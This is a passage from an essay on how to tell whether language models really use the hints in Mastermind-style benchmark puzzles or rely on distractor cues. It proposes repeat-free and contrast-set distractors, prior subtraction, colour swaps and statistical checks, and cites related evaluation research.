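If the right code never repeats a colour, the simplest repair is to use only distractors that don't repeat one either. The hint-blind rule then cannot reject any option, so it scores 25% at every size. A puzzle needs three close distractors, and a repeat-free code has 4 repeat-free neighbours at (2, 4), 6 at (3, 5) and 8 at (4, 6). For example, if the colours are orange, black, brown and pink, the repeat-free neighbours of "orange, black" are "brown, black", "pink, black", "orange, brown" and "orange, pink". An evaluator may have to drop a few small puzzles in which the earlier guesses already include too many of the neighbours.

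Random repeat-free distractors are even cleaner, because if the program draws right and wrong codes in the same way, no preference among codes can favour the right ones. The table compares three solvers on the published puzzles with random distractors and on rebuilt ones, at (2, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 6).

| Solver | Published distractors | Random repeat-free distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-blind rule | 33%, 48%, 66% | 25%, 25%, 25% |
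| Picks the option sharing most colours with the first guess | 29%, 36%, 46% | 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Counts colours correctly in the first hint only | 49%, 55%, 61% | 50%, 52%, 52% |

The last solver uses a hint, but its curve becomes almost flat. Most of its rise on the published puzzles came from distractors with repeated colours, which contain fewer different colours and so fit the count less often. A flat curve well above 25% would therefore show that a model uses the hints and that the published distractors caused the rise. A model that checks all the hints and notices some of the contradictions should still score higher on bigger puzzles, because they have more hints.

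The other fix is to draw the right codes from all possible codes, including those with repeats. With random distractors, the hint-blind rule again scores 25% overall, but it does much better when the right code has no repeats. At (4, 6) it scores 66% on those puzzles and 9% on the rest. At (2, 4) the figures are 33% and about 0.05%. A model that relied only on the hints should do about equally well on both kinds of puzzle.

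*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) makes a similar comparison. Its benchmark, CenterBench, has 9,720 questions about sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Half of the sentences describe something plausible, while the others have the same grammatical structure but describe something odd, such as a mailman who seats a waiter. Each of the six levels of complexity adds one more nested clause.

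Three models answering without extended reasoning scored about 80% at level 1 and between 24% and 52% at level 6. Plausibility made little difference at the first two levels, but by level 6 the models scored more than nine percentage points higher on plausible sentences. On the easiest questions, such as who did what, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 99.2% on plausible sentences and 95.4% on implausible ones at level 1. At level 6, those scores fell to 80.9% and 43.0%, but with extended reasoning they were 94.6% and 91.9%.

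Madhusudan and colleagues also report each model's median gap across all levels and question types, which was 14.6 points for DeepSeek-V3, 22.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.8 for Claude. These medians are hard to reconcile with an average gap of about nine points at the hardest level, unless gaps in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. Some gaps did go in the opposite direction, such as on questions about the consequences of an action, where the models got 20.4% right for implausible sentences and 14.8% for plausible ones.

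The growing gap is good evidence that familiar content matters more when a sentence is hard to parse. But the comparison doesn't isolate plausibility, because the implausible sentences also use different nouns and rarer phrases such as "neighed at". Madhusudan and colleagues accept that they changed word associations too, but argue that these are part of what makes a sentence plausible. In Mastermind, an evaluator can match the two groups more closely by choosing puzzles of the same size with the same number of hints and similar guesses.

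New distractors can also introduce a new cue. With close repeat-free distractors, a solver that copies colours from the first guess would score about 21% at (4, 6), below chance. When the answer lacks two of the guess's colours, changing one of the answer's colours to make a distractor often adds one of the missing two, so the distractor matches the guess better than the answer does. Rerunning the simple baselines on the rebuilt puzzles would reveal such a cue.

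Abdallah and colleagues took a similar precaution when they varied the fame of wrong answers. They had GPT-4o write 20 candidates for each question, chose among them by fixed rules, and checked that fame was only weakly related to plausibility (a rank correlation below 0.24). Even so, some of their famous wrong answers seem to have been easier to reject. Matching is easier in Mastermind because a program can list every possible wrong code and calculate all the properties an evaluator wants to match.

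### Let each distractor contradict one hint

Repeat-free distractors still contradict more hints in bigger puzzles. An evaluator can remove that difference by using distractors that each contradict exactly one hint, whatever the puzzle's size. A model that detects 20% of contradictions would then reject each distractor 20% of the time and score about 31%, whether the puzzle had one hint or five. If the model's score still rose with puzzle size, it would have to be detecting a larger share of the contradictions, which would be evidence of better deduction.

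The puzzle from Knuth's article shows how to find such distractors. Its answer is 3632. After the first three guesses, seven codes are still possible:

- 3632
- 3662
- 4562
- 4625
- 5532
- 6425
- 6623

The six wrong codes fit the first three hints and contradict only the last, so a solver who ignored the last hint could not eliminate any of them. If the evaluator chose 4562, 4625 and 6425 as distractors, the hint-blind rule would always fail, because only the correct code repeats a digit.

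Many puzzles don't have three such codes. In the (5, 7) puzzle where the last hint reduces three possible codes to one, only two wrong codes contradict that hint alone. The evaluator can add codes that each contradict only one earlier hint. This is useful anyway, because if every distractor contradicted the last hint, a model could succeed by attending only to the most recent text.

A falling score on these puzzles would be hard to interpret, because the model might be using the hints less or might have more trouble finding a single contradiction in more text. A rise is more informative, provided that the distractors also have no repeats whenever the right code has none.

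### Change the feedback so that another option is right

In Knuth's puzzle, the last guess is 1462, and each of the seven remaining codes would produce different feedback. An evaluator can therefore keep the guesses, the first three hints and the options, and change only the feedback on the last guess:

| Feedback on 1462 | Right option |
|---|---|
| one black hit, one white hit | 3632 |
| no black hits, three white hits | 4625 |
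| one black hit, two white hits | 6425 |
| two black hits, one white hit | 4562 |

Every version is a puzzle that the program could have produced. Each option is right once, so a model that ignores the feedback and picks the same code in every version scores exactly 25%. This holds at every size and for any bias toward particular codes. Copying doesn't help either, because the guesses are the same in every version.

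Scoring the four versions as six pairs makes the test stricter, because the model earns a point for a pair only if it gets both versions right.

| Solver | Average accuracy | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same option | 25% | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% | 6% |
| Counts colours in the last hint, then picks a favourite | 50% | 17% |
| Uses all the hints correctly | 100% | 100% |

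Two versions may be easier to find than four in small puzzles. With only two, the evaluator has to rely on the pair score, because a model that always picks one of the two answers gets 50% on average without using the feedback.

A contrast set is a group of nearly identical problems with different answers. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made them for ten datasets. Experts changed a few words or an image, for example turning "two" dogs into "three", so that the right answer usually changed too. Models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests, and the drop was especially clear when they had to get every problem in a set right. Making around 1,000 problems took about a week of one person's work.

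The purpose was to expose gaps in datasets similar to the missing repeats in Mastermind. In one well-known dataset of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the first sentence implies the second. A model can use those words to score well without understanding the sentences.

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". Failure shows that a model hasn't learned the rule, but a model can pass a few variations without having learned it. The researchers also thought changes that alter the right answer were very difficult to automate, because a program would usually have to solve the task. But a program can solve Mastermind, so an evaluator can make thousands of sets and check every answer.

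Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, automated the process for logic problems with a solver, changing for example "to the right of" to "to the left of". Some changes altered the answer and others didn't. When Gemma 3 27B reasoned step by step about problems from FOLIO, a set of logic problems, its accuracy stayed at about 81% to 82% through two changes that preserved the answer. Individual answers kept switching from right to wrong and back, however. Thatikonda and colleagues measure this with a flip rate:

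$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{right to wrong}+\text{wrong to right}}{\text{all problems}}.$$

Reordering the hints in a Mastermind problem doesn't change the answer. A model that switches options as often after reordering as it does after new feedback isn't following the logic, even if its average accuracy looks steady.

Scoring whole sets of questions instead of single questions can lower even a nearly perfect score. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly but was consistent across all the reformulations of a question only 60.3% of the time. Turning on its reasoning mode raised its consistency to 85.4%. Pair scores will usually be lower than ordinary accuracy, so an evaluator should compare them with the chance level for pairs and with pair scores at other sizes.

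### Subtract the prior preference

An evaluator can also try to remove the model's preferences from the scores. The method is to subtract the log-probability that an option has without the hints from the one it has with them:

$$D(a)=\log P(a\mid x)-\log P(a\mid x_0),$$

where x is the full prompt and x₀ is the same prompt without the hints. The model's choice is the option whose probability the hints raised the most. Holtzman and colleagues proposed this with a short phrase from the task, such as "because", as the second prompt.

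Here is how it could work for the puzzle whose answer is "orange, black", with invented numbers:

| Option | With the hints | Without the hints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange, black | −2.9 | −3.1 | +0.2 |
| orange, brown | −2.7 | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| brown, black | −2.8 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| orange, orange | −4.5 | −4.6 | +0.1 |

Choosing by the plain score gives "orange, brown", which the model already scored highly without any hints. Choosing by the difference gives "orange, black". If a preference for repeat-free codes causes the whole rise, subtracting that preference should leave accuracy at about 25% at every size, but if the hints cause the rise, it should remain after the subtraction.

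The effect of copying would also remain, because the hints mention colours and can make those colours more probable regardless of the feedback. An evaluator could remove this effect by keeping the guesses in the second prompt and deleting only the feedback.

Holtzman and colleagues had a different problem in mind. When a question has several good answers, such as "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath", they compete for probability, and the one on the list may lose to a worse but more common phrase. Mastermind codes have only one wording, so this competition hardly arises. The method is still useful for removing preferences, but it doesn't always improve accuracy:

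| Test and GPT-3 version | Without the question | Plain score | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, 175 billion parameters | 10.6% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy, 175 billion | 36.2% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag, 175 billion | 43.5% | 57.6% | 53.5% |
| BoolQ, 2.7 billion | 62.2% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

On ARC Easy, many right answers are stock phrases that are probable even without the question, so subtracting the model's preference for them removes the points that preference added. The score should drop in Mastermind for the same reason if the model prefers repeat-free codes, and that drop is the result the evaluator is looking for. HellaSwag depends partly on whether an ending makes sense by itself, which the subtraction doesn't account for. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, the small model did best when it ignored the passage. Holtzman and colleagues think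 the questions were too hard for it.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested six models and found that subtraction helped when the prompt didn't list the options. It generally hurt models that did better with the options listed. MastermindEval seems not to list them, so it is the more favourable case. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that the method penalises an option that the model rates highly as an answer to many questions. In Mastermind, that could push the model towards strange codes. In the example above, "orange, orange" nearly won because its probability started so low that a tiny increase counted in its favour.

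An evaluator should therefore treat a drop after subtraction as supporting evidence and check it against the contrast sets. The deletion check already provides the scores without hints, so subtraction adds almost no work.

### Rename the colours

Replacing colour names with arbitrary symbols tests whether the model's preferences depend on the words. If the model favours "black" because the word is common, the effect should disappear when "black" becomes "K7". A preference for lists without repeats might survive the change, as would any real deduction, so renaming is a poor way to tell whether the model is using the hints or following the rule that ignores them.

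Renaming the symbols can also create new difficulties. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), asked more than a hundred versions of language models to count repeated symbols. Changing the symbol or the separator changed how far several models could count, sometimes with little change in the number of tokens. Mastermind scores could therefore drop after renaming because the model handles the new symbols badly, and the problem would be worse if each symbol took two tokens.

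Swapping colours is safer. The evaluator can swap every pink and green in both the hints and the options, then average the scores over several swaps of this kind. The prompts still look normal, and preferences for particular colours cancel out. If the rise remains, those preferences didn't cause it.

### Look at the codes the model writes

The models' very low free-answer scores on bigger puzzles fit both a strong preference for repeat-free codes and a little use of the hints. We would learn more by examining the wrong answers.

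If the models prefer repeat-free codes, far more than 28% of the codes they write at (4, 6) should have no repeats. If they also use the hints, their wrong codes should fit more hints than chance predicts. A random repeat-free code at (4, 6) fits the colour count of the first hint about 45% of the time. A model whose codes fit it 80% of the time would be using the hint, even if it never wrote the right answer.

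For a fair comparison with the multiple-choice test, the models shouldn't reason in writing before they answer. An evaluator can ensure this by scoring all 16, 125 or 1,296 possible codes and finding where the right one ranks among those without repeats. A model that ignores the prompt's guesses and feedback would rank the right code in the middle on average, at every puzzle size. This method also needs no distractors.

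Choosing from options can be harder than writing an answer. Abdallah and colleagues found 1,529 cases in which one of five models had answered a factual question correctly without options. They then asked the same model to choose between the right answer and three wrong answers that were all more famous. The models chose correctly only 52% of the time. A multiple-choice score can therefore understate what a model knows as well as overstate it.

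### How many puzzles are enough?

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on N puzzles is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The Hugging Face user whoisjones splits the (2, 4) puzzles in *mastermind_24* into 24,433 for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. At 50% accuracy on 3,000 puzzles, the standard error is √(0.25/3000), or about 0.009, so the true accuracy should lie within about 1.8 percentage points of the measured one. The smallest puzzles repeat the same deductions with different colours, so they provide less information than the same number of independent puzzles would. Treating puzzles with the same deduction as one group would give a more accurate margin of error.

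The rise in score from one puzzle size to another is more useful than any single score. Suppose that deleting the hints lowers a model's scores on three sizes from 31%, 45% and 62% to 28%, 42% and 59%. The model does worse at every size, but its score still rises by 31 points, so the hints can't be causing the rise. With 3,000 separate puzzles behind each score, the difference between two rises has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a difference of four points would be hard to attribute to chance.

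Correcting for chance matters most when the number of options changes or when the evaluator compares multiple-choice scores with scores on written answers. Qian and colleagues' formula replaces negative results with zero, which would be a mistake here because it would hide a possible preference for wrong codes. Without that step, Qwen-2.5 3B's 22% on the smallest puzzles becomes −0.04, which suggests such a preference.

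When the same puzzles appear with and without a change, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing the two averages. Suppose that accuracy on 3,000 puzzles drops from 62% to 59%, because 300 answers go from right to wrong and 210 go from wrong to right. McNemar's test looks only at the answers that changed:

$$z=\frac{300-210}{\sqrt{300+210}}\approx 4.0.$$

A drop this large would almost never happen by chance. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a z of only 2.4. The flip rate is 17%, which can't be seen from the three-point drop in accuracy alone.

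Gupta and colleagues show that small samples make scores less precise. They tested Qwen-2.5 7B on 1,000 languages but GPT-5 on only 30, because of the expense. On the labelling task, the 95% interval runs from 88.2% to 89.2% for Qwen and from 79.9% to 87.1% for GPT-5.

### From results to causes

No single check covers all four explanations, so an evaluator draws a conclusion from the combined results. In the table, "rise" means the increase in accuracy from the smallest puzzles to the largest.

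| Pattern of results | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| The rise survives without hints, and accuracy is about 25% at every size with random repeat-free distractors | A preference for repeat-free codes causes the rise |
| The rise survives without the feedback but disappears without the guesses | The model copies from the guesses |
| The rise disappears without the feedback, and accuracy is flat but above 25% when each distractor contradicts one hint | The model uses the hints equally well at every size, and bigger puzzles give it more chances to reject wrong options |
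| Pair scores rise with size, and so does accuracy when each distractor contradicts one hint | The model really uses the hints better in bigger puzzles |
| About half of the rise survives without hints, and pair scores are above chance | A preference and the hints both contribute |
| The rise disappears with arbitrary symbols but survives when colours change places | The model has trouble with the symbols, and the test says little about the cause of the rise |
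| Accuracy still rises on rebuilt puzzles, with or without hints | The rebuilt options contain a new cue |
| Pair scores are high, but the model rarely writes the right code | The model can check codes against hints but can't find them reliably |
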